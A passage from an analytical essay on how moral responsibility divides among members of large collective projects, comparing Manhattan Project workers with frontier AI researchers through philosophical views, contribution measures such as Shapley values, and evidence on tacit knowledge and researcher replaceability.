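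The plutonium bomb had more than one group of this kind. It would not have been built if all the physicists at Los Alamos had refused to work, or if all the machinists who cut uranium for the Hanford reactors had refused (supposing that nobody replaced them). Parfit acknowledges that his rule needs an addition when there is no single smallest group, as when five people stand on a platform that needs four. So his rule doesn't pick out the scientists as the people who really made the bomb.

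### Three assassins

Kaiserman agrees with Zimmerman about the pie but thinks Zimmerman went too far in denying that responsibility is ever lower when several people are involved. Kaiserman compares three cases.

- **One Assassin.** A shoots V, and V dies.
- **Two Assassins.** A and B shoot V at the same time. Either bullet would have been enough.
- **Hardy Victim.** A and B shoot V at the same time. Neither of them knows that V is so hardy that only two bullets will kill him.

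In Two Assassins, the death is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. A's shot is connected to the death exactly as it was when A acted alone, so A is just as responsible. Hardy Victim is a case of joint causation, in which the shots are sufficient together but not separately. A's shot only contributed to the death, so A is less responsible than when acting alone, and how much less depends on how the two contributions compare.

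A's responsibility is reduced because A's shot needed help, whether from a person or an accident, and not because B takes a slice of the pie. To show this, Kaiserman replaces B with a gun on a shelf that happens to go off at the right moment. Nobody else is responsible for the death now, but A is still only as responsible as in Hardy Victim.

Kaiserman's ranking is surprising because it makes A more responsible in Two Assassins, where V would have died anyway, than in Hardy Victim, where V would have lived if A had stayed at home. He measures how far an act goes towards being enough for the result. Measuring contribution by the difference an act makes would reverse the order of these two cases. His ranking also covers only responsibility, not blame. A may deserve the same blame in all three cases, because A meant to kill in each.

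Zimmerman would answer that the effect of every shot depends on other conditions, such as the laws of physics, a clear path and a victim without a bulletproof vest, and he sees no reason to treat B's bullet differently from these. Kaiserman replies that when we decide who is responsible, we treat some facts as causes and others as background, and that the choice depends largely on what we regard as normal and proper. He admits that the distinction is hard to draw in general.

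Kaiserman and Ludwig disagree mostly about where to draw this line. Ludwig treats the other gang members' blows as background, so each man is fully responsible. Kaiserman counts B's bullet as a cause, so A is only partly responsible. Ordinary work is harder to classify than a shooting. When Bowls started his shift, he could rely on hundreds of other people starting theirs, much as he relied on the electricity supply. But their work was also essential to making plutonium, and it seems wrong to describe the bomb as if one lathe operator had made it against a background of physicists. Kaiserman's version is easier to believe because it lets us say that the cook had less to do with the bomb than Oppenheimer did.

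Almost every contribution to the bomb or to a frontier model is a case of joint causation. A batch of uranium slugs can't destroy a city on its own, and a better way of filtering training data isn't enough to make a model. So Kaiserman can say that the machinist and the researcher are each less responsible for the result than someone who made it alone would be.

Belonging to a group does not by itself change how responsible a person is. Kaiserman compares two cases in which a man kills someone on his own initiative to further a terrorist organisation's aims. In the first he is a member, and in the second the organisation has expelled him without his knowledge. The organisation may be responsible for the death only if he was still a member, but he is equally responsible in both cases because he did and intended the same thing. Kaiserman therefore rejects the idea that each member receives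 a share of the group's responsibility.

Some philosophers find that idea attractive because of disasters for which a group seems responsible but no individual does. One of their examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sailed with its bow doors open and sank off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. The judge threw out manslaughter cases against seven senior employees. Communication in the company was so poor that nobody could prove they had known of earlier sailings with the doors open.

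Kaiserman suspects that in such cases we can often find someone responsible by looking further back. A drunk driver may have no control over the car but did control the drinking, and members of a badly organised company may be responsible for having left it that way. This applies to a researcher who helped set up a laboratory's system for reporting faults, but hardly at all to a machinist who followed procedures written by others. The difference comes from their positions, not from how many colleagues they had.

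### Taking part without making a difference

Ludwig and Kaiserman both assume that each person contributed something, but Kutz's account of complicity doesn't require that a person made a difference. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, Kutz (2000) writes that the greatest harms of modern life are collective and that individuals rarely make a difference to them. If people are accountable only for the difference they make, no one is accountable for what we do together.

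Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 1,000 planes and 8,000 crewmen took part, and probably 35,000 civilians died, though more recent estimates are lower. The same number of people would have died if 999 planes had flown, so each crewman can say that he made no difference and could not control the result.

Kutz still holds the crewmen accountable. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), he treats intentional participation as a threshold that makes a person accountable "in some form", which leaves open how accountable each of them is. Levine thinks nobody should accuse the crewmen of homicide, but that they have a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa doesn't have. He thinks this connection calls for regret and self-scrutiny. Levine's view is much milder than Ludwig's, on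 which each crewman could be as responsible as if he had burned the city alone.

The philosopher Björn Petersson thinks that Kutz gives up on causation too easily. A crewman may be right that Dresden would have burned without him, but he may still have helped to cause the fire. His bombs were part of what burned the city, and without them it would have burned in a slightly different way or at a slightly different time.

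Petersson also points out that causation is sometimes the only basis we have for assigning responsibility. The fishermen who fished out the cod off Newfoundland had no common project, and the stock would have collapsed even if one trawler had stayed in port. If none of them intended to take part in anything collective, Kutz has no way to hold any of them responsible.

Petersson takes one example from a television sketch about a blind young neo-Nazi whose mother secretly replaces his swastika badges with harmless symbols. Petersson imagines the young man joining a march that stirs up violence, where the sight of him in his harmless badges calms things down. The young man intends to take part, but all he does is reduce the harm. Petersson says we can blame him for trying, but surely not for the violence.

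Lawyers disagree along similar lines. Kutz describes a man who overhears a plan to rob a liquor store and, without telling the burglars, keeps watch for them outside. If the police never come, he has made no difference to the burglary, but Kutz would still count him as an accomplice, provided he was there during it. The legal philosopher Gardner, in *Complicity and causality*, argues that a person must make a difference to a wrong to be complicit in it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, goes further than Kutz and blames everyone who knowingly takes part, whether or not they contribute. That would include a machinist who knew about the bomb and cared only about his wages.

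The disagreement about causation matters little for the machinist and the researcher, since both plainly contributed. It matters more for people whose work may not have contributed, such as a Hanford worker whose slugs all failed inspection, or an AI researcher whose experiments the company abandoned before it trained the model.

Petersson also argues that a tiny fraction of an atrocity can still be an atrocity, and this point does affect them both. Dividing 35,000 deaths equally among 8,000 crewmen gives more than four deaths each. If we take 200,000 as a round figure for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, dividing them equally among 485,000 workers gives about two-fifths of a death each. Few people would call that negligible. So even someone who accepts the dilution principle can't infer from the size of the Manhattan Project that the machinist's share was too small to matter.

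### What is left for small teams

If Zimmerman and Ludwig are right, a person's responsibility doesn't shrink as the group grows, so working in a small team doesn't make anyone more responsible. A machinist who knew what he was making would have been as responsible among half a million people as among five. Step 4 of the argument, that whoever contributes more is more responsible, is then false, and it doesn't matter whether the researcher contributes more than the machinist. As on Kutz's view, neither the researcher nor a machinist who knew can use a negligible share as an excuse. Bowls's excuse was ignorance, and he would have had the same excuse in a workshop of three.

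Kaiserman's view is consistent with step 4, since he thinks that responsibility varies with contribution. But then we have to look at each person's contribution rather than the headcount. Suppose, for simplicity, that contributions to a project add up to 100. In a team of twenty equals, each member contributes 5. In a project of a thousand people, one designer might contribute 10 while the other 999 average about 0.09. The designer contributes twice as much as anyone on the small team, even though the project has fifty times as many people.

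Headcount is still some evidence of how much a person contributed. If we know only that one person worked in a team of twenty and another on a project of a thousand, we should guess that the first contributed more. But we already know how the machinist's job differed from the researcher's, and that difference doesn't depend on headcount.

Kaiserman's view also makes sense of what happens when a company grows. A new colleague who takes over half of a researcher's experiments reduces her contribution to the next model. A new salesperson hardly affects that contribution, and neither changes what she contributed to the previous model.

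### From killing to risk

Nearly all of these cases involve a harm that happens, usually because someone wants it to. The harms that people fear most from frontier AI have not happened, and a researcher may think they are unlikely. If they never happen, no one can be responsible for them, although people may still be responsible for exposing others to the risk.

If such a harm does happen, people can be responsible for it without having been sure it would. Kaiserman thinks it is enough that they knew, or should have known, that their action carried a large enough risk of that kind of outcome. Ludwig also includes harms that people should have foreseen. But the men at the aquarium knew the child would drown, and neither philosopher says how unlikely the harm can be before the comparison fails.

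Parfit explains why a low probability isn't always an excuse. It may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should take seriously the same chance of killing a million people. Low probabilities also add up. Suppose each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. Ten reactors with a thousand such components each would run that risk a million times in a hundred days, so we should expect about one catastrophe.

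Risks of this kind are like the thefts from the armoured car. Each component adds its own small danger, so we can attribute part of the total risk to each engineer. But hiring more engineers to add more components wouldn't make anyone's part smaller, because the total risk would grow. So dividing risk in this way doesn't support the idea that responsibility shrinks as a group grows.

Other risks arise only when different people's work is combined. A training method might be harmless until another team connects the model to outside systems. No one's work creates a separate part of the danger, so the case is closer to the tank example, where every bucket helped to drown the child.

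Ludwig also thinks responsibility depends on who is acting together. The staff of one AI company build a model together, so he would hold each of them fully responsible for the harms they foresee from it, even if the total is the sum of many small harms. Rival companies don't act together, so if their models cause separate accidents, each company's staff are responsible only for their own. But if the danger comes from all the companies at once, for instance because they are racing each other and neglecting safety, anyone who can see this happening is in the same position as the men paid by the bucket.

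Responsibility is hardest to judge for researchers who join a frontier laboratory to make its models safer. They intentionally take part in building the model, which may be enough for Kutz to hold them accountable in some form if it causes a disaster. Petersson would hold them responsible only if their work helped to bring the disaster about, and some of them may, like the young man in the cute badges, have made it less severe. A safety researcher and a teammate could therefore differ widely in their responsibility for the same disaster.

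## Ways of measuring one person's contribution

Step 3 of the argument is that a core-team researcher contributes more to the result than a worker in a huge project does. Whether that is true depends on what "contributes" means, since a machinist can be as essential to an experiment as the physicist who designed it.

Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have found several ways to quantify a contribution, and a made-up example shows how they differ. A project has one specialist and 100 interchangeable workers. It succeeds if the specialist and at least 50 workers take part, and otherwise it fails completely. All 101 people take part. This is close to what people seem to imagine when they compare a researcher with rare skills to a machinist.

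### Taking one person away

The simplest method is to remove one person, leave everyone else in place and see what changes. The project fails without the specialist, so the specialist scores 1. Removing one of the 100 workers leaves 99, still far more than the project needs, so each worker scores 0.

Measuring each person's contribution by what would have changed without them can miss what the group did together. If a project could have succeeded without any single one of its hundred workers, this measure puts each contribution at zero and so the total at zero, even though the project would have failed if they had all stayed at home. Each Allied crewman over Dresden could also have said that his absence would have made no difference, and that excuse is no more convincing from someone on an AI team.

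### Distance from being pivotal

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern assign some responsibility to people who could have been pivotal if others had acted differently. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make that person pivotal. Someone who isn't a cause at all gets 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter gets 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters gets 1.

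In the toy project, the specialist again gets 1. A worker is pivotal only when exactly 50 workers take part, so 50 others would have to drop out first. Each worker therefore gets 1/51, or about 0.02.

People seem to judge contributions in a similar way. *Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) reviews experiments in which participants rated how much each team member contributed to the team's result. In a cooking contest where one high score was enough, participants rated each of three high scorers lower than a lone high scorer. A model based on Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings closely.

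This measure depends on how many people a group can spare, not on how many it has. In a 100–99 vote, each winning voter gets 1, six times as much as each voter in the unanimous group of eleven. If a project had half a million workers and could spare only ten of them, each worker would get 1/11. In a team of twelve where any one member could do the whole job, each member would get 1/12.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, since a component with a degree of responsibility of 1 can bring the whole system down by failing. A laboratory that trains two people for every job applies the same idea to its staff, which lowers each person's degree of responsibility.

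The measure can be crude because it counts only the smallest number of changes that would make a person pivotal. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example where voters with several votes may split them. A person with one vote then has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 even if another voter has 1,000 votes, because the one vote would decide the result if the other voter split theirs evenly.

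### Averaging over every order of joining

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a third method in game theory in 1953. People join the project one at a time, and we record how much each adds on arrival. A person's Shapley value is the average amount they add across every possible order of joining.

If a project needs a specialist and at least one of two workers, the three people can join in six orders. In two, the specialist comes first and the next worker completes the project. In the other four, the specialist comes second or third and completes it. The specialist's value is therefore 4/6, and each worker's is 1/6.

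The full project works the same way:

1. In a random order, the number of workers who arrive before the specialist is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, which gives 101 possibilities.
2. The specialist completes the project if at least 50 workers have already arrived. That covers 51 of the possibilities, so the specialist's value is 51/101, or about 0.505.
3. In the other 50 cases the specialist arrives early and the fiftieth worker completes the project. The workers are interchangeable, so they split 50/101 equally and get about 0.005 each.

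The specialist's value is 102 times a worker's. If a second specialist takes part and only one of them is needed, each specialist's value is 13/101 (0.129), about a quarter of the lone specialist's.

To see why, imagine that people arrive at random over a day and that the fiftieth worker arrives at about noon. A lone specialist completes the project by arriving in the afternoon, which happens half the time. When there are two specialists, one of them completes it only if both arrive in the afternoon. If either arrives in the morning, the project then lacks only workers, and the fiftieth worker completes it at noon. Both specialists arrive in the afternoon about a quarter of the time, and each is the earlier of the two in half of those cases. So each completes the project about one time in eight, compared with one in two for a lone specialist. A third specialist would reduce each one's value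 to about 0.044.

Adding a second specialist takes away more than half of the first one's value. The two together have only about 0.257, and each worker's value rises by about half, from 0.0050 to 0.0074, although the workers are doing exactly what they did before. These figures assume the second specialist is on the project. Someone at another company who could have done the job doesn't affect the calculation unless we decide to include them.

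Shapley values look like shares because they always add up to the value of the whole. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists this assumption among the rules from which Shapley derived his formula, along with a rule that people in identical positions get the same amount. Shapley was working out what players could expect to receive from a game. Anyone who thinks responsibility is not a fixed total to be divided among people has no reason to apply the first rule to it.

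The total can also be less than 1 if some of the risk was unavoidable. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If both had braked, the first would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so the chance of a crash would still have been 0.12. They divide the remaining 0.88 between the cars, giving 0.64 to the first and 0.24 to the second, because the first was more likely to stop if it braked. Mu and Najib don't present these figures as degrees of moral responsibility.

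### How likely the result was

The fourth measure comes from Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*. He objects that the law often treats trivial help as full participation. He cites a 1925 Alabama case about someone who took lunch to a maker of bootleg liquor so that the work could continue. Under the rule in that case, the person who brings the lunch is guilty of making the liquor.

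Kaiserman's measure starts with a set of events that together were enough for the result, but would not have been enough if any one of them were missing. For each event, we take the probability of the result given that event and the normal background conditions. The event's contribution is this probability divided by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the events in the set.

Suppose you win a prize by rolling a six and tossing heads. Your chance of winning is 1/2 given the six and 1/6 given the heads. These add up to 2/3, so the six's share of the causation is three quarters and the heads' share is one quarter. In experiments that Illari and colleagues describe, people also rated the six as more of a cause than the heads. The two count equally on the other three measures, since the prize needed both.

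To apply this to the toy project, we have to say how likely each person was to take part. Let each worker have had a 90% chance of joining, which made it practically certain that there would be enough of them, and let the specialist have had a 10% chance. Success was then almost certain given that the specialist joined, but only 10% likely given that a particular worker did. One specialist and 50 workers make a set with nobody to spare. The probabilities add up to 1 + 50 × 0.1 = 6, so the specialist contributed 1/6 and each worker 1/60. (Many different groups of 50 workers would do, but the figures are the same for each.)

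If the specialist had been 90% likely to join, the figures would be nearly equal, at about 0.022 and 0.020. The specialist's skill and work are the same in both versions, so on this measure a specialist stands out because the project was unlikely to get one. Kaiserman makes the same point about two people who help a killer, one by selling him a gun and the other by finding the victim. The gun seller contributed little if guns were easy to buy and the victim was hard to find, but much more if the reverse was true.

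The table gives the results for the toy project. The last column adds a second specialist who was also 10% likely to join.

| Measure | Lone specialist | Each worker beside a lone specialist | Each of two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one person | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.129 |
| Kaiserman | 0.167 | 0.017 | 0.095 |

All four measures rank the lone specialist above the worker, so step 3 has some support if the researcher resembles the specialist and the machinist resembles the worker. But the size of the gap varies a lot between measures. The specialist contributes 10 times as much as a worker on Kaiserman's measure and 102 times as much on Shapley's.

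### When everyone is essential

The toy project has more people than it needs, but some work needs everyone involved. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production as a series of tasks in which one failure can ruin the whole product. He named the model after the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made those rings malfunction.

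Each worker in the model has a skill level, q, the average fraction of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. Leaving aside machinery and other capital, expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. If five people each preserve 95% of the value, the product keeps about 77% of its maximum value (0.95⁵). If one of the five does nothing and nobody takes over the task, that person's q is 0, so output is also 0.

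Removing any one of the five therefore loses 100% of what the team produces, and these five losses add up to 500%. The arithmetic is correct, but each loss comes from a separate hypothetical case in which a different person is missing, so the five aren't parts of one total.

So "I did a fifth of it" can be misleading. It may be a fair way to divide a bonus, but it is false if it implies that the other four would have produced four fifths of the result without you. This team would have produced nothing without any one of its members, and saying so about one member doesn't diminish what the others contributed.

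The same holds for a large project. If a product needs a thousand tasks and a different person does each one, removing any one person loses everything, so each is as essential as each of the five. The losses from removing each person separately add up to 100,000% of the product's value. Kremer also points out that his model counts tasks, not workers. A project with half a million workers could have only a few dozen tasks that must not fail, with thousands of people on each. The Manhattan Project kept going despite high turnover among its builders, so it can't have depended on any particular builder, though it did need to find replacements.

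The damage from one person's mistake also depends on whether anyone checks the work. In one version of the model, people inspect it between stages and throw out anything faulty before they waste more effort on it. When inspection catches a bad uranium slug, only that slug is lost, but an unnoticed mistake in a model's training code could spoil months of other people's work. If the two projects differ in this way, the researcher is closer to an O-ring than the machinist was, but a laboratory could change this by checking its code more carefully.

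Kremer's model also gives a reason to be careful about treating high pay as proof of a large personal contribution. In the model, two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one, and firms group workers of similar skill. On a product with 100 tasks, a team whose members each preserve 99% of the value produces about 62 times as much as a team whose members each preserve 95%, and its members' pay is higher by the same factor. So a very high salary may reflect a small advantage in skill multiplied by the reliability of 99 colleagues.

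### What raises a contribution

Being essential raises a person's contribution, and having a substitute lowers it. The effect of having spare people in other roles is less obvious. The next table keeps one specialist and 100 workers in the toy project and varies only how many of those workers the project needs.

| Workers needed out of 100 | Specialist's Shapley value | Each worker's Shapley value |
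|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.901 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| 90 | 0.109 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The specialist is essential and does the same work in every row. But when the project needs all 100 workers, the specialist's value is no higher than theirs. On this measure, a rare expert has a higher value than the other people only if the project can spare some of them.

If the project's size varies instead, but it always requires half the workers, the specialist's Shapley value is about 0.545 with 10 workers, about 0.5005 with 1,000, and still slightly more than a half with half a million. The specialist's score for removal and on Chockler and Halpern's measure is 1 at every size. So a specialist on a project as large as the Manhattan Project can contribute nearly as much as one on a project of eleven people.

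Belonging to a small team also does not guarantee a large contribution. If a team of five can succeed only with its leader and at least one of the other four members, the leader's Shapley value is 0.8 and the others get 0.05 each, about a tenth as much as the specialist in the 101-person project.

A defender of step 3 could reply that we should compare teams whose members are all essential. Each person's Shapley value is then 1/5 in a team of five and 1/50 in a team of fifty. Kaiserman's measure gives the same figures if everyone was equally likely to take part. On these two measures, a member of the smaller team contributes ten times as much.

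The Shapley value gives this result because the values must add up to the whole, so the average is always higher in a smaller group. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that a value of this kind measures each player against the others in the same model, whereas Chockler and Halpern designed their measure for comparisons between models. The researcher and the machinist worked on different projects, so we need a comparison between models. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives every member of both teams a value of 1.

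Kaiserman does compare different cases, so his measure helps the defender more. But his sets of causes can contain any kind of event, including gas leaks and short circuits. A five-person AI team relies on a data centre, a chip factory and other people's published research, so its set contains far more than five causes, and having few employees doesn't make that set smaller.

Step 3 is therefore true of some researchers, those who are essential to their project, have no substitute, and work alongside people the project can spare. It would also have been true of some physicists at Los Alamos. Team size is at most a rough sign that these conditions hold.

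### Objections to measuring at all

The philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues that causation has no degrees and only appears to. As Illari and colleagues explain her argument, we could measure a contribution by how close it came to being necessary for the result or to being sufficient, and we have no general reason to prefer either measure. The answers can differ widely, as they do for the assassins. If either bullet alone would have killed, each assassin's contribution is 1/2 on Chockler and Halpern's measure and 1 on Kaiserman's. If both bullets were needed and the two shots contributed equally, the figures are reversed.

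Braham and van Hees, in *Degrees of Causation*, prefer a generalised form of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power. The ordinary index counts the possible groups of participants in which a person would be pivotal, then divides that count by the sum of everyone's counts. Although this index and the Shapley value are both meant to capture how often a person is pivotal, in the toy project the index gives the specialist about 0.12 and the Shapley value gives 0.505.

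Illari and colleagues reply that a measure can be useful without being the only correct one. Nutritionists score diets in different ways and still agree that a poor diet causes disease. This is a good answer when the measures give the same ranking, as they do for the lone specialist and the worker. It helps less when comparing one of five equals with one of fifty, because two measures show no difference and the other two show a tenfold one. A claim about team size depends on that comparison. Illari and colleagues also accept that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility.

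The measures are all hard to apply in practice because they require us to know how the result depends on who takes part. This was given in the toy project, but nobody knows it for a frontier model, and nobody can train the same model again without a particular researcher to find out. Small choices in describing a case can also change the answer. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a girl named Suzy throws a rock that breaks a bottle just before her friend's rock would have. Her degree of responsibility is 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the description records whose rock hit first and which alternatives it allows.

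Real projects also rarely succeed or fail outright. Without one researcher, a model might come out a month later or score slightly worse on some tests. Measuring contributions would be easy if each person's work added a separate amount to the result. For example, if one company puts 80% of the pollution into a river and another puts in 20%, those are the amounts that would disappear without each company. The Shapley value gives the same figures, so it is natural to call them shares. Some research may work this way, with many small improvements that add up, while other research may be more like Kremer's model, where the parts multiply. The same person's contribution could be modest if the parts add up and indispensable if they multiply.

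None of the four measures includes what a person knew or intended. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the average of a person's degree of responsibility over all the situations the person thought possible beforehand, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets. His degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0. But if each marksman thinks he is as likely as any other to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

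A doctor who unknowingly prescribes a fatal drug can have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a degree of blame of 0, although the blame rises if we calculate it from what the doctor ought to have known. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible, and partly to blame, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They say that whether his decision was morally wrong also depends on what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had.

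## Scarce know-how and the reply that someone else would do the work

In the toy project, adding a second specialist cut the first one's Shapley value from about 0.5 to 0.13. A real project may employ only one specialist, but someone elsewhere might take over if that specialist refused. People appeal to this possibility when they say that someone else would have done the work if they hadn't. According to step 2 of the argument, core-team researchers can't use that reply because their know-how is scarce.

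The relevant factor here is replaceability, the degree to which someone else in the person's place would have produced the same result at about the same time. Studies of other sciences give some idea of how replaceable AI researchers are likely to be. Whether being replaceable excuses anyone is a moral question, not a factual one, and the answer could be no even for a machinist whom the Army could have replaced in a day.

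### Know-how that nobody has written down

The usual explanation for the scarcity is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and contact with skilled people and find hard to write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea in the 1950s, later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side of the fall, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn must vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it wouldn't help anyone ride.

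The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing among physicists. His 1974 paper *The TEA Set* followed British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. No one built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had spent time with people who already had one working, and a middleman who had read about the laser but never built one couldn't teach others to build it. Secrecy explains part of the difficulty, because some laboratories withheld information from their competitors. But builders also sometimes didn't know which details mattered. For instance, the wires to one component had to be short, and a visitor could copy the layout of a working laser without either side realising that the length of the wires was important.

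Nuclear weapons seem to have depended on similar know-how. The physicists of the Manhattan Project at first expected producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, a count that may include soldiers, and many of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) conclude that if design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to go through something like the original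 invention.

Later bomb programmes give this view some support. Los Alamos took a little over two years to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its own until August 1949. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and employed people who had worked at Los Alamos, but didn't test one until October 1952. A lack of know-how may not be why these programmes took longer, though. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other things a country needs, including fissile material, money and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

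Other evidence suggests that scarce know-how is less of a barrier. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years. They never had to build it, though, and Collins's physicists got stuck at the building stage.

Tacit knowledge is scarce only when few people get the chance to practise. Thousands of other Americans could run a lathe like Bowls's, though he couldn't have learned to run it from a manual alone. But only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so only their staff get to learn from the mistakes made along the way.

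Some AI know-how is scarce simply because companies keep it secret. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If a few paragraphs could speed up a competitor, the knowledge in them can't be very tacit. Such secrets help a company stay ahead, but they do little to make any one employee hard to replace, because colleagues can read the same documents.

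### When leading scientists disappear

*Superstar Extinction*, a 2010 paper by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examined how the premature and unexpected deaths of 112 eminent life scientists affected their collaborators' research. It compared more than 5,000 of these collaborators with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors survived. After a death, the collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down. The effect depended more on whether they had worked on similar ideas to the scientist who died than on whether they had worked in the same place, so they had apparently lost a source of ideas.

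A fall of 5% to 8% is a real loss but far from a collapse, and it covers only the people who had worked with the star. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay and other colleagues looked at whole subfields and found that after a star's death, collaborators published less in the field while outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders filled the star's place with different research, which drew on different earlier work and was unusually likely to become highly cited.

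The economist Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars, and German universities lost about one in seven of their physicists and chemists and nearly one in five of their mathematicians. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody. Because politics, not research quality, decided who was dismissed, Waldinger could compare departments as if they were in an experiment.

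His results depend on whom he studied. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found no sign that scientists who stayed became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones. An earlier version of the paper did find that productivity fell by 13% for physicists and 16.5% for chemists who lost a co-author of average quality. *Quality Matters* (2010) found a larger effect on students, estimating that when the quality of a mathematics faculty rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), a doctoral student's chance of later becoming a full professor rose by 10 percentage points.

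In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger also compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

All this suggests that scientists are hard to replace for the people who depend on them most closely, and that a department can take decades to recover from losing many at once. It doesn't suggest that a field stops when one person leaves. The comparison with AI is loose because an AI researcher who quits, unlike a scientist who dies or is exiled, often joins a competitor, which gains the know-how her old company loses.

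### The market for AI researchers

Pay is the most visible sign of scarcity. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people could expect such sums. The New York Times then reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic's staff cost it $107,000 each per month, but that average includes recruiters and salespeople, so it is weak evidence of who is scarce.

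High pay can reflect a small advantage in skill multiplied by a large computing budget, much as it can reflect reliable colleagues in Kremer's model. In early 2026 Anthropic was spending about $18 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. If one researcher's ideas make this spending 1% more productive, those ideas are worth about $180 million a year. The runner-up for the job might have found improvements worth $100 million. The first researcher would then be worth $80 million more, but the company would still have had a good model with the runner-up. Deitke reached the top of the market by 24, so others can presumably learn the work within a few years.

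Anthropic's filing to go public contains warnings too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks that stood out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz headed one part of a close reading of the filing "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People". However, technology companies routinely warn about losing key staff in their prospectuses, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes such filings as mostly repetitious boilerplate. The listing will test how much the company depends on individuals because, as Palazzolo points out in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, it makes many of the staff millionaires, if not billionaires, who no longer need the salary.

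The speed with which companies catch up with one another is evidence against this. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and coding tests, and published a description of how it had trained the model. DeepSeek did this in about four months without hiring away the team behind o1, because it had good researchers of its own and knew that such a model was possible.

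People also carry know-how between companies. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Two of the researchers who wrote the LLaMA paper at Meta helped found the French company Mistral in 2023, and it released its first model within months. OpenAI and Meta kept building models, so both could do without the people who left. But those people made a large difference to the industry, because they had enough know-how to start competitors, which few others could have done.

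Step 2 is therefore partly true. A few people have know-how that would take a company months or longer to replace, but most research staff probably don't.

### Whether AI makes researchers easier to replace

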